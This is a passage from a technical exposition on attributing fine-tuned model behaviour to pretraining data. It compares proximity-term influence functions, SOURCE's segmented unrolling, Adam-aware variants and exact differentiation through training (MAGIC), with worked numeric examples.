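The optimality condition requires the downhill slope $-\nabla L_{ft}$ at the end of training to equal $\alpha$ times the distance travelled. Here the slope and the distance are both 2, so the right $\alpha$ for this model is 1. A longer run would end with a smaller slope and a greater distance, so its $\alpha$ would be smaller. In a network, the slope and the displacement are vectors, and a single number can match them only if they point in the same direction, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure. Even with the best $\alpha$, then, the formula usually describes a model somewhat different from the one the developers trained.

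### How much of a shift survives in each direction

The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along each of which the loss has a single curvature $h$. The Jacobian has the same directions. It multiplies a shift in the pretrained weights along each of them by

$$\frac{\alpha}{h + \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, only 0.0099 of the shift carries over in a direction of curvature 1, because the fine-tuning data almost entirely determine the weights there. Half of the shift carries over at curvature 0.01, and 0.909 of it at curvature 0.001. The table also shows a much weaker and a much stronger penalty.

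| Curvature $h$ | $\alpha = 0.0001$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.0909 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As $\alpha$ grows, every fraction approaches 1 and the Jacobian approaches the identity matrix, which Ruis and colleagues in effect assumed it to be. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the fraction falls to zero wherever the loss curves upward but stays at 1 where the loss is exactly flat. In that limit, pretraining data affect only what the fine-tuning data leave undetermined. Gradient descent in the valley $\tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$ likewise erases the starting value of $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and preserves that of $\theta_1 - \theta_2$.

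A large network has many flat directions. Suppose developers fine-tune a two-class classifier with 100 million weights on 10,000 examples, and measure its curvature with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian. Each example adds curvature in at most one direction, so at least 99.99% of the directions are flat. This does not mean that almost all pretraining influence survives, because a small shift along a flat direction barely changes the model's predictions on any fine-tuning example, and probably has little effect on queries that resemble those examples. Predictions on queries unlike the fine-tuning data could change more.

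The inverse pretraining Hessian $H_{pt}^{-1}$ also gives more weight to flat directions, because it divides a document's gradient by the pretraining curvature. The highest-scoring documents therefore tend to be those whose gradients lie in weight directions that neither dataset constrains much but to which the query is still sensitive.

The fraction can be misleading when the curvature $h$ is negative. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $h = -0.005$, the fraction is 2, so fine-tuning doubles the shift. This effect can be real, because gradient descent drives two nearby starting points on a ridge further apart. But the fraction grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $-0.01$, and at $h = -0.02$ it is $-1$, which would mean fine-tuning reverses the shift. Once $h$ is below $-\alpha$, the model is not at a minimum of the penalised loss and the derivation no longer applies. Chen and colleagues use a solver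 that can handle negative eigenvalues, but it leaves these reversed fractions in the score. Bao and colleagues avoid them by using the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the model's outputs.

The choice of $\alpha$ can also change which document ranks first. Suppose the query is equally sensitive to two directions, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature 0.001. Document A shifts the pretrained weights by 10 units along the steep direction, and document B shifts them by 1 unit along the nearly flat one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, about 0.1 units of A's shift and 0.91 of B's remain after fine-tuning, so B has more influence. With $\alpha = 1$, 5 units of A's shift and 0.999 of B's remain, so A has more influence. It is therefore worth repeating any ranking made with this formula at several values of $\alpha$.

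### Adding a new task head

Chen and colleagues derive Case 2 for a network that gets a new head, as in their image classifiers. Fine-tuning now trains the shared parameters, which start at $W_{pt}$, together with the head $\Theta$. The head has no pretrained values to stay close to, so the penalty covers only the shared parameters:

$$W_{ft}, \Theta^* = \arg\min_{W,\,\Theta}\; L_{ft}(W, \Theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert W - W_{pt}\rVert^2.$$

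Now there are two optimality conditions, one for $W$ and one for $\Theta$. Differentiating both with respect to the weight $\varepsilon$ on a pretraining example gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} H_W + \alpha I & C^\top \\ C & H_\Theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dW_{ft}/d\varepsilon \\ d\Theta/d\varepsilon \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha\; dW_{pt}/d\varepsilon \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $H_W$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the shared parameters. The head's Hessian $H_\Theta$, the mixed derivatives $C$ and the pretrained weights' response $dW_{pt}/d\varepsilon$ are defined as in the frozen case. Solving the system gives the responses of both groups of weights, and multiplying these responses by the query's gradients gives the score.

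The bottom row says that $d\Theta/d\varepsilon = -H_\Theta^{-1}C\,dW_{ft}/d\varepsilon$, so the head readjusts to a change in the features exactly as it does on a frozen network. Substituting this into the top row leaves

$$\frac{dW_{ft}}{dW_{pt}} = \alpha\,(S + \alpha I)^{-1}, \qquad S = H_W - C^\top H_\Theta^{-1} C.$$

The matrix $S$ is the curvature of the loss along the shared parameters if the head readjusts each time they change. It is never larger than $H_W$ when $H_\Theta$ has only positive eigenvalues. A new head therefore makes the loss flatter along the shared parameters, so more of a shift in their pretrained values carries over to their fine-tuned values.

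The example with one shared weight $w = 2$, one head weight $\theta = 3$ and fine-tuning loss $\tfrac12(\theta w - 6)^2$ is an extreme case. There $H_W = 9$, $C = 6$ and $H_\Theta = 4$, so $S = 9 - 36/4 = 0$. The head can fit the target for any nonzero $w$, so fitting the fine-tuning data does not require changing $w$, and the entire pretraining shift remains after fine-tuning for any $\alpha$. Ignoring the head's readjustment would give the remaining fraction as $\alpha/(9 + \alpha)$, or about 0.001 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

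As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $dW_{ft}/dW_{pt}$ approaches the identity matrix and the result becomes the formula for frozen layers, because an infinitely strong penalty is equivalent to freezing. A finite penalty on $W$ cannot remove flat directions that lie entirely in the head, such as adding the same constant to every class output, so the system still needs a little damping. Chen and colleagues set a damping constant of $10^{-6}$ for the fine-tuning stage in addition to $\alpha$.

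They used Case 2 to study how the amount of fine-tuning matters. They fine-tuned all the convolutional layers of their bird-and-frog network, with a new head, on photographs from eight other classes. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the average absolute score from 0.22 to 0.15. They conclude, as one would expect, that pretraining data matter less after more fine-tuning. But they appear to have used the same $\alpha$ for both networks, and neither the number of examples nor the number of steps enters the formula. The decline must therefore come from the different gradients and curvature where the longer run ended, so it does not directly measure how much of the starting point remained.

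### Factors of two and a missing α

The published formulas differ from those above, which matters for implementation. Chen and colleagues penalise $\alpha\lVert W - W_{pt}\rVert^2$, without the half, so differentiating gives $2\alpha$ in their equations wherever $\alpha$ appears here. The value of 0.01 in their experiments therefore corresponds to 0.02 in the convention used here. A direction of curvature 0.01 then passes on two thirds of a shift, instead of the half that $\alpha = 0.01$ would give here.

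Bao and colleagues keep the half in their main text but drop the minus sign and the leading $\alpha$. Their score has the form

$$\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{pt}(z, \theta_{pt}).$$

If $f$ is the query's loss, a positive value now marks a helpful document. These values are used only to rank documents, so a constant factor makes no difference. The $\alpha$ inside the inverse has to stay because it can change the ranking.

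The shorter formula changes the score's unit. The full score, multiplied by $-1/N$, predicts how much deleting the document from a pretraining set of $N$ examples changes the query's loss. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the shortened score is 100 times as large. To recover the prediction, one must first multiply the shortened score by $-\alpha$.

The missing factor also matters when a developer wants to know whether a wrong answer comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning data. Under the same penalised objective, the influence of a fine-tuning example $x$ is

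$$-\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top (H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{ft}(x, \theta_{ft}),$$

with no leading $\alpha$, because $x$ acts on the fine-tuned weights directly. Comparing this with a pretraining score that lacks its $\alpha$ would exaggerate the role of pretraining a hundredfold in the example.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the fine-tuning loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and that training reaches it. Pretraining data then have no influence on the fine-tuned model, which is the problem the proximity term was meant to solve. The score from the full formula correctly goes to zero as $\alpha$ does. The shortened formula instead approaches $\nabla f^\top H_{ft}^{-1}H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}$, which is generally not zero. It would therefore still rank documents, and the ranking would not show that deleting any of them would leave the model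 unchanged.

### Training with a real proximity term

Some developers do add this penalty to the training loss. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call it L²-SP, where SP stands for starting point. They argue that ordinary weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, makes little sense for a network whose pretrained weights are already useful. L²-SP instead pulls the inherited weights towards their pretrained values and only the new output layer towards zero.

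They tested the penalty on image classifiers pretrained on large collections of objects or scenes. On a dataset of indoor scenes, accuracy was 79.6% with weight decay and 84.2% with L²-SP. The gain was smaller on the largest of their four training sets, from 85.3% to 86.4%. The penalty also preserved much more of the original skill. When they put the old output layer back on networks fine-tuned on indoor scenes, accuracy on the pretraining task had dropped by 24.1 percentage points with weight decay, but only 5.3 points with L²-SP.

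If a model was fine-tuned with the proximity term, that term is part of its actual objective, and $\alpha$ is the value used in training. The influence formula then needs no penalty beyond those used in training, provided that training got close to the optimum. The separate penalty on the new layer, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$, adds $\beta I$ to $H_\Theta$, which removes the flat directions in that layer.

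Li and colleagues also derive the fraction $\alpha/(h + \alpha)$, from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the final weight is a weighted average of two values:

$$\frac{h}{h + \alpha}\,(\text{optimum without the penalty}) + \frac{\alpha}{h + \alpha}\,(\text{pretrained weight}).$$

Differentiating with respect to the pretrained weight gives the Jacobian again. The paper's appendix omits the factor of one half when it states the penalty, but its equations match the version that includes it. Weight decay has the opposite effect on the Jacobian. It adds curvature in every direction, including those the fine-tuning data leave flat, so a run that continued to the optimum would gradually lose its dependence on the pretrained weights in those directions too.

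In *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021), L²-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on target datasets chosen to differ from ImageNet, the pretraining data. Combining the two, with weight decay on the upper layers so that they could specialise, worked best in most settings and on all but one of the datasets. These results concern accuracy, not attribution, but they suggest that one $\alpha$ for every layer may be a crude description of how far a network should move. The derivation can easily allow a separate strength for each weight. If a diagonal matrix $D$ holds these strengths, the Jacobian becomes $(H_{ft} + D)^{-1}D$.

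Li and colleagues tried a version of this in which each weight's strength depends on how sensitive the pretrained network's predictions are to that weight. It was no more accurate on the new tasks than the plain penalty. For influence scores, however, the idea has an interesting consequence if one takes it further and measures distance with the whole pretraining Hessian, so that the penalty is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\theta - \theta_{pt})^\top H_{pt}(\theta - \theta_{pt})$. Holding $H_{pt}$ fixed, the Jacobian is $(H_{ft} + \alpha H_{pt})^{-1}\alpha H_{pt}$. Its last factor cancels the inverse in the response to the example, which leaves

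$$-\,\alpha\,\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top\,(H_{ft} + \alpha H_{pt})^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z, \theta_{pt}).$$

This closely resembles a single-stage score for a model trained on both datasets together, with weight $\alpha$ on the pretraining loss, and it uses one inverse instead of two. The plain proximity term penalizes movement equally in every direction of weight space, whereas this penalty mainly discourages changes that would worsen the model's performance on its pretraining data. Ordinary fine-tuning includes neither penalty, so the choice between them must depend on which better predicts the results of retraining.

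### The same Jacobian in meta-learning

*Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) uses the proximity term for a different problem, meta-learning. This kind of meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of many small tasks from a few examples. An inner loop fine-tunes the network on one task. An outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to improve the result, which requires the initialization Jacobian.

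The standard method, MAML, takes a few gradient steps on each task and differentiates through them. Rajeswaran and colleagues wanted to take many steps, but they note that the resulting weights then depend less and less on the starting weights, and eventually not at all. They added the proximity term to the inner loss to keep this dependence strong. They write the term's strength as $\lambda$ and the Jacobian as $(I + H/\lambda)^{-1}$, which equals $\lambda(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, the formula above with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. They used strengths of 2.0 and 0.5, much larger than the very small values Chen and colleagues had in mind.

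One of their experiments tested the formula directly on a regression problem simple enough to have an exact solution. With enough inner steps, the computed gradient matched the true one after five iterations of the linear solver, but had a small error after two.

They also compared their method with first-order MAML, which replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix. On a task with 20 handwritten characters and one example of each, the first-order method reached 89.4% accuracy, while the implicit method reached 94.5% with gradient descent in the inner loop and 96.2% with a second-order optimizer. On small photographs from five classes, all the methods scored between 48% and 50%, with margins of error mostly of almost two points, so using the Jacobian made no clear difference. The first-order results come from earlier papers, which makes the comparison less strict.

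Meta-learning also offers a way to judge whether a value of $\alpha$ is reasonable. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the penalty as the result of a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped belief about each weight centred on its starting value. If $L_{ft}$ is the average negative log-likelihood over $n$ examples, the prior's variance is $1/(n\alpha)$. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 images with a strength of 0.02 in the convention used here, so the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Their formula in effect assumes that fine-tuning typically needs to change a weight by about 0.1, which one can compare with how much the weights of real models change.

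According to the same 2026 paper, the iterative solver introduces its own errors, which make the implicit method numerically less stable than first-order MAML. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that such errors can be controlled, but their proof assumes that the penalised loss is strongly convex and that the inner-loop weights are close to its optimum. They could meet the second requirement by training longer on the penalised loss. Training an ordinary fine-tuned model for longer on its fine-tuning loss would bring the weights closer to a minimum of that loss, but the proof does not bound their resulting distance from the penalised optimum.

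## What changes if one differentiates through the fine-tuning steps instead?

The proximity term replaces the actual fine-tuning run with an optimization problem that nobody solved. Bao and colleagues justify this by assuming that a fine-tuned model retains its general capabilities, so its weights should still be close to the pretrained ones. Unrolling needs neither the proximity term nor this assumption, because it treats fine-tuning as a finite sequence of updates and differentiates through each one.

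### One factor for every step

With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, each step of fine-tuning computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_k).$$

Suppose $\theta_k$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$. The first term passes the shift on unchanged, and the gradient changes by $H_k\delta$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_k$. The next weights therefore shift by $(I - \eta H_k)\delta$. Over $K$ steps these factors multiply, and their product is the initialization Jacobian:

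$$\frac{d\theta_{ft}}{d\theta_{pt}} = (I - \eta H_{K-1})\cdots(I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0).$$

Training does not have to reach a minimum for this to hold, and no Hessian needs an inverse.

In the one-weight model, fine-tuning starts at 3 on the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 7)^2$ and stops at 5. A single step with $\eta = 0.5$ reaches 5, because $3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$. The curvature is 1, so the step multiplies a shift in the starting point by $1 - 0.5 = \tfrac12$, which is the true Jacobian. Two smaller steps with $\eta = 0.293$ also end at 5, and each multiplies the shift by 0.707, which again gives ½ overall. The proximity term gave this answer only for the right $\alpha$, but here the learning rate and the number of steps determine it.

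Differentiating through the steps also works where the loss has negative curvature. Suppose gradient descent on the loss $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$ starts at 0.5 with $\eta = 0.05$. The curvature there is negative, so the first step multiplies a small shift in the starting weight by 1.05. As the weight approaches the minimum at 1, the curvature rises to 8 and the multiplier falls to 0.6. About 11% of the original shift remains after ten steps, and longer training shrinks it toward zero.

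With a new task head, one tracks shifts in both the shared parameters $W$ and the head. The shared parameters start with a shift $\Delta W$, and the head starts with none because its random initial values do not depend on pretraining. If $W$ stays frozen, its shift remains $\Delta W$, and each step turns the head's shift $\delta$ into $(I - \eta H_\Theta)\delta - \eta C\,\Delta W$. With enough steps, $\delta$ converges to $-H_\Theta^{-1}C\,\Delta W$, the readjustment in Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1. If training stops early, the head makes only part of that readjustment, which unrolling captures but the theorem does not.

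### SOURCE: one average for each stage

A real fine-tuning run may have thousands of factors, each with its own Hessian, and pretraining has many more. Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE (Segmented Stationary Unrolling for Counterfactual Estimation) to avoid computing these factors one by one. SOURCE divides training into segments and uses one average Hessian, one average gradient and one average learning rate for each segment. For a fine-tuned model, the natural segments are pretraining and fine-tuning.

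Let fine-tuning have $K_2$ steps, learning rate $\eta_2$ and average Hessian $H_2$. All its factors are now the same, and their product is

$$(I - \eta_2 H_2)^{K_2} \approx e^{-\eta_2 K_2 H_2}.$$

The exponential of a matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix, with each eigenvalue replaced by its exponential. Along a direction of curvature $h$, fine-tuning therefore multiplies a shift in the starting point by $e^{-\eta_2 K_2 h}$. The shift shrinks quickly where the curvature is high and persists where it is close to zero.

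The first stage has to provide the shift. Extra weight $\varepsilon$ on a pretraining example adds $-\eta_1\varepsilon\,g$ to the weights at each pretraining step, where $g$ is the example's gradient. The steps that follow then shrink this push. If $j$ steps remain, the push ends up as $-\eta_1\varepsilon\,(I - \eta_1 H_1)^j g$. Adding up the pushes from all $K_1$ steps and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives a geometric series:

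$$\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\varepsilon} = -\eta_1\sum_{j=0}^{K_1-1}(I - \eta_1 H_1)^j g \;\approx\; -\left(I - e^{-\eta_1 K_1 H_1}\right)H_1^{-1}\,g.$$

In practice an example appears only in some of the small batches on which training runs, but averaging over random batches leads to the same expression. Multiplying the pieces gives the two-stage score:

$$\frac{d f(q)}{d\varepsilon} \approx -\,\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top\, e^{-\eta_2 K_2 H_2}\left(I - e^{-\eta_1 K_1 H_1}\right)H_1^{-1}\,g.$$

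Bae and colleagues score the effect of removing the example, so their version has a factor of $1/N$ in place of the minus sign, where $N$ is the number of pretraining examples.

The pretraining term resembles the single-stage influence function, but with $(1 - e^{-\eta_1 K_1 h})/h$ in place of $1/h$. When $h$ is large, the exponential is negligible and the two factors are nearly equal. As $h$ approaches zero, $1/h$ grows without limit, but the new factor approaches $\eta_1 K_1$, the furthest that $K_1$ equal pushes can move the weights.

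The derivation makes two main assumptions. The first is that the Hessian and the example's gradient each have the same mean at every step of a segment. The second is that the Hessians and gradients at different steps, and the Jacobians of different segments, are statistically independent, which lets Bae and colleagues replace the average of a product with the product of averages. Randomly drawn batches do vary independently, but the weights barely change from one step to the next, so the Hessians and gradients of neighbouring steps are correlated, and SOURCE does not account for this. The exponential also requires $\eta h$ to be small. If $\eta h$ exceeds 1, every step reverses the sign of a shift, which an exponential cannot reproduce because it is always positive.

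The error from using an average Hessian depends on how the Hessian changes during fine-tuning. With a single weight and a fixed learning rate, the derivative through the fine-tuning steps is a product of many factors close to 1. This product depends almost entirely on the sum of the curvatures, so averaging them loses little. With many weights, the steep directions can turn during training. A shift that starts in a flat direction may then lie in a steep one later, and an average Hessian does not preserve that order.

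Averaging the gradients can cause a more visible error. Suppose the one-weight model was pretrained to convergence, with checkpoints saved at weights of 2 and 3. The gradient of the training number 4 is $-2$ at the first checkpoint and $-1$ at the second. With a single pretraining segment, SOURCE averages these to $-1.5$ and estimates the response as 1.5, although the true response is 1. Dividing pretraining into two segments fixes this, because the exponential for the later segment removes the earlier segment's contribution. More segments generally make SOURCE more accurate but add computation.

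Unlike step-by-step unrolling, SOURCE estimates an example's effect averaged over random batch orders, so one does not need to know when the example appeared in training.

### Reading α as a length of training

Bae and colleagues point out that a simpler function behaves much like the one in the pretraining term:

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K h}}{h} \approx \frac{1}{h + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

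The right-hand side is an inverse Hessian with damping $\lambda$. Researchers usually tune damping by hand, but here it follows from the learning rate and the number of steps.

The next step is not in their paper, but it takes only a line of algebra. Multiplying both sides by $h$ and subtracting from 1 gives

$$e^{-\eta K h} \approx \frac{\lambda}{h + \lambda}.$$

The left-hand side is the fraction of a shift that survives fine-tuning according to SOURCE. The right-hand side is the fraction that survives with a proximity term, with $\alpha = \lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. The penalty that Chen and colleagues added in their analysis therefore acts roughly like a limit on how long fine-tuning ran.

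For $\eta K = 100$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.01$, the surviving fractions are:

| Curvature $h$ | Unrolling, $e^{-100h}$ | Proximity term, $0.01/(h + 0.01)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.368 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.005 | 1.65 | 2 |
| −0.02 | 7.39 | −1 |

The proximity term and unrolling agree closely in nearly flat directions. For positive curvature, the gap is widest around $h = 0.025$, where the proximity term preserves about 0.28 of a shift and unrolling only 0.08. At higher curvatures the absolute gap narrows but the ratio grows very large, because the share preserved by unrolling falls exponentially with $h$, while the share preserved by the proximity term falls only about as fast as $1/h$. With negative curvature, unrolling enlarges a shift by a finite amount and, unlike the proximity term, never reverses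 it.

The difference in steep directions can change how documents rank. Suppose document A shifts the pretrained weights by 100 units along a direction of curvature 1, and document B shifts them by 1 unit along a direction of curvature 0.001. The query is equally sensitive to both directions. The proximity term leaves 0.99 units of A's shift and 0.91 of B's, so A ranks first. Unrolling leaves almost none of A's shift and 0.905 units of B's, so B ranks first.

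The conversion is only approximate, even where the two formulas behave alike. In the one-weight model, covering half the distance in many small steps takes $\eta K = 0.69$, because $e^{-0.69} = \tfrac12$. The conversion then gives $\alpha = 1.44$ and a surviving fraction of 0.59. Matching both the endpoint and the true fraction of ½ requires $\alpha = 1$.

Within these limits, one can use the conversion to judge whether an $\alpha$ is plausible. For plain gradient descent, $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ corresponds to $\eta K = 10{,}000$, for example a million steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The strength in Chen and colleagues' experiments, 0.02 in the convention used here, corresponds to $\eta K = 50$, or 5,000 steps at the same rate. Learning rates typical of careful fine-tuning give a much larger $\alpha$. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned one image classifier with a rate of $10^{-4}$ and a momentum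 of 0.9. Momentum carries part of each update into the next, so they divide the rate by $1 - 0.9$ to get an effective rate of 0.001. A thousand steps at this rate give $\eta K = 1$ and therefore $\alpha = 1$, whereas Chen and colleagues assumed an $\alpha$ much smaller than 1.

If one uses the damped form for pretraining and the proximity form for fine-tuning, the SOURCE score turns into

$$-\,\alpha\,\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top (H_2 + \alpha I)^{-1}(H_1 + \lambda I)^{-1} g, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\eta_2 K_2}, \quad \lambda = \frac{1}{\eta_1 K_1}.$$

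This is the score from the proximity term with a damped pretraining Hessian, except that the Hessians and the gradient are averaged over each stage instead of taken at its end. The two derivations give nearly the same formula, although one starts from an optimum that fine-tuning may not have reached and the other from the steps it took.

### Why Adam breaks this reading

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Both optimizers keep a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, $v$. Each update divides the first average by $\sqrt{v}$, so a weight with usually tiny gradients takes steps about as large as one with big gradients. The learning rate $\eta$ alone therefore no longer determines how far a gradient moves the weights.

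Bae and colleagues extend SOURCE to such optimizers by treating the division as a fixed matrix $P$ within each segment. Each step's factor becomes $I - \eta P H$, and the damping changes from $\lambda I$ to $\lambda P^{-1}$. Rearranging as before gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{ft}}{d\theta_{pt}} \approx (H_2 + D)^{-1}D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{\eta_2 K_2}\,P^{-1},$$

which is the Jacobian for a proximity term with a separate strength for each weight. For Adam, the strength for weight $i$ is about $\sqrt{v_i}/(\eta_2 K_2)$. After 1,000 steps at a rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, $\eta_2 K_2$ is 0.03. A weight with typical gradients of $10^{-3}$ then has a strength of 0.033, and one with typical gradients of $10^{-5}$ has 0.00033. No single $\alpha$ describes both weights, and applying the rule for plain gradient descent would have given 33 for each.

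AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta w$ per step, where $w$ is the decay strength. This multiplies shifts by $1 - \eta w$ per step, even in flat directions. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, with $\eta = 3\times10^{-5}$ and $w = 0.01$, so decay removes only about 0.03% of a shift in 1,000 steps. Weight decay therefore hardly weakens the model's dependence on its pretrained weights in a fine-tuning run of ordinary length.

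Treating $P$ as fixed is an approximation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain that removing an example also changes the running averages, which carry the change into later steps. The average of squared gradients is in the denominator of the update, so the update is not linear in the gradient. Their method, AdamW-influence, alters the gradient at one step and follows the effect on the weights and both averages together.

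Deng and colleagues tested the method by removing single examples from single updates, retraining, and correlating the predicted effects with the measured ones. For GPT-2 with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the rank correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.37 for a method that assumes plain gradient descent. For Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions at a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.33. At a rate twelve times higher, they were only 0.28 and 0.16. Modelling the optimizer correctly helps, but large steps still make the linear approximation inaccurate. The error also grows with the number of steps between the removed example and the end of training. This matters for pretraining documents, which are separated from the final model by all of fine-tuning and usually much of pretraining.

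### Exact differentiation through training

When Bae and colleagues published SOURCE in 2024, they knew of no one who had used exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 weights. Unrolling requires the weights at every step, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

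They treat the trained model as a function of the weights on the training examples. The seed, the data order and every other random choice are fixed, so the same example weights always lead to the same model. The state of training includes Adam's running averages as well as the model's weights. The calculation then works backward:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state.
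2. Load the state and the batch from one step earlier. Compute how extra weight on each example in the batch would have changed the query's loss through this step, and add the result to that example's score.
3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier state, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

Step 3 multiplies a vector by one factor of the Jacobian, so the full matrix is never needed. The result is the exact derivative for this particular run, but it still gives a linear prediction of the effect of removing an example completely.

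Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models, including Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight language model that they fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA adapters. When they removed a random 1% of the instruction data, the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.97. Two established methods, including influence functions with EK-FAC, did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

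These results are much better than influence functions usually achieve, but they concern the fine-tuning data. The backward pass ends at the pretrained weights, which Ilyas and Engstrom take as given. By then it has computed the derivative of the query's loss with respect to those weights, $\nabla f(q)^\top\,d\theta_{ft}/d\theta_{pt}$. If fine-tuning begins with fresh running averages, this is exactly the product of the query gradient and the initialization Jacobian. Chen and colleagues and Bao and colleagues introduced the proximity term to obtain this quantity. MAGIC computes it as a by-product, without an $\alpha$ or a Hessian inverse.

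One could in principle continue the backward pass through pretraining, but this has worked poorly so far. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on a language model with 86 million weights that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every backward step, which multiplies it by between $10^{53}$ and $10^{66}$ over 30,518 steps. The usual 32-bit number format only holds values up to about $3\times10^{38}$, and about 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but the linear datamodeling score was then only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, each measured on 12 subsets and neither distinguishable from chance.

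The method worked well over short stretches of 100 steps. Lee and colleagues applied it to four of these for a model with 152 million weights, and the median linear datamodeling score was at least 0.86 in each. SOURCE cannot overflow in this way if it uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, because that matrix has no negative curvature and so none of SOURCE's exponentials exceeds 1. But with that matrix, SOURCE also misses cases where a shift really does grow.

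MAGIC needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as a fixed starting point, which leaves the data from those steps without scores. That is acceptable for studying the later data, but tracing behaviour to pretraining requires scores for the early data too.

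An exact derivative for one run may also be a poor guide to another. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09. Such rankings are suited to explaining why one particular model behaves as it does. To estimate how a document usually affects models trained this way, one would have to average MAGIC's scores over several runs, whereas SOURCE at least averages over batch orders by design. *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)*, a page in the documentation of the attribution library Bergson, rates SOURCE as somewhat more accurate than influence functions at one checkpoint and somewhat less accurate than MAGIC.

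### Implicit for pretraining, step by step for fine-tuning

Unrolling works best when training is short and learning rates are small, as is usually the case in fine-tuning. Pretraining is far too long to unroll. Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) therefore treated the two stages differently in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*. They wanted to choose pretraining settings, such as the weight of each training task, that would make the model perform better after fine-tuning. This requires the derivative of the fine-tuned model's loss with respect to those settings.

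They use the same chain of three factors as a multi-stage influence function. For pretraining, they assume that the weights reached a minimum and differentiate the optimality condition. If the setting is the weight on one pretraining example, this gives the familiar $-H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z)$. For fine-tuning, they note that the Jacobian would be zero at a stable minimum. They give two ways to avoid this, a proximity term or a limited number of unrolled steps, and choose the second. Differentiating both optimality conditions would have meant changing the fine-tuning objective and tuning two sets of approximations that affect each other.

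To attribute behaviour to pretraining data, the scheme would start from the query gradient and differentiate backward through fine-tuning to get $a = (d\theta_{ft}/d\theta_{pt})^\top\nabla f(q)$. The remaining steps would be the same as with a proximity term, except that $a$ would replace $\alpha v_1$, so there would be no $\alpha$ to choose. The pretraining half of the calculation would still depend on assuming that pretraining reached a minimum, or on damping to compensate if it didn't.

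In their two real-world applications, Raghu and colleagues used a much cruder version, unrolling a single step and only for the new head. With the shared layers held fixed, the head's response is $-\eta C\,\Delta W$. The actual fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data) in one application and 200 in the other. One step can be a poor approximation of a long run. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, a shift keeps 99% of its size after one step but only 0.004% after 1,000.

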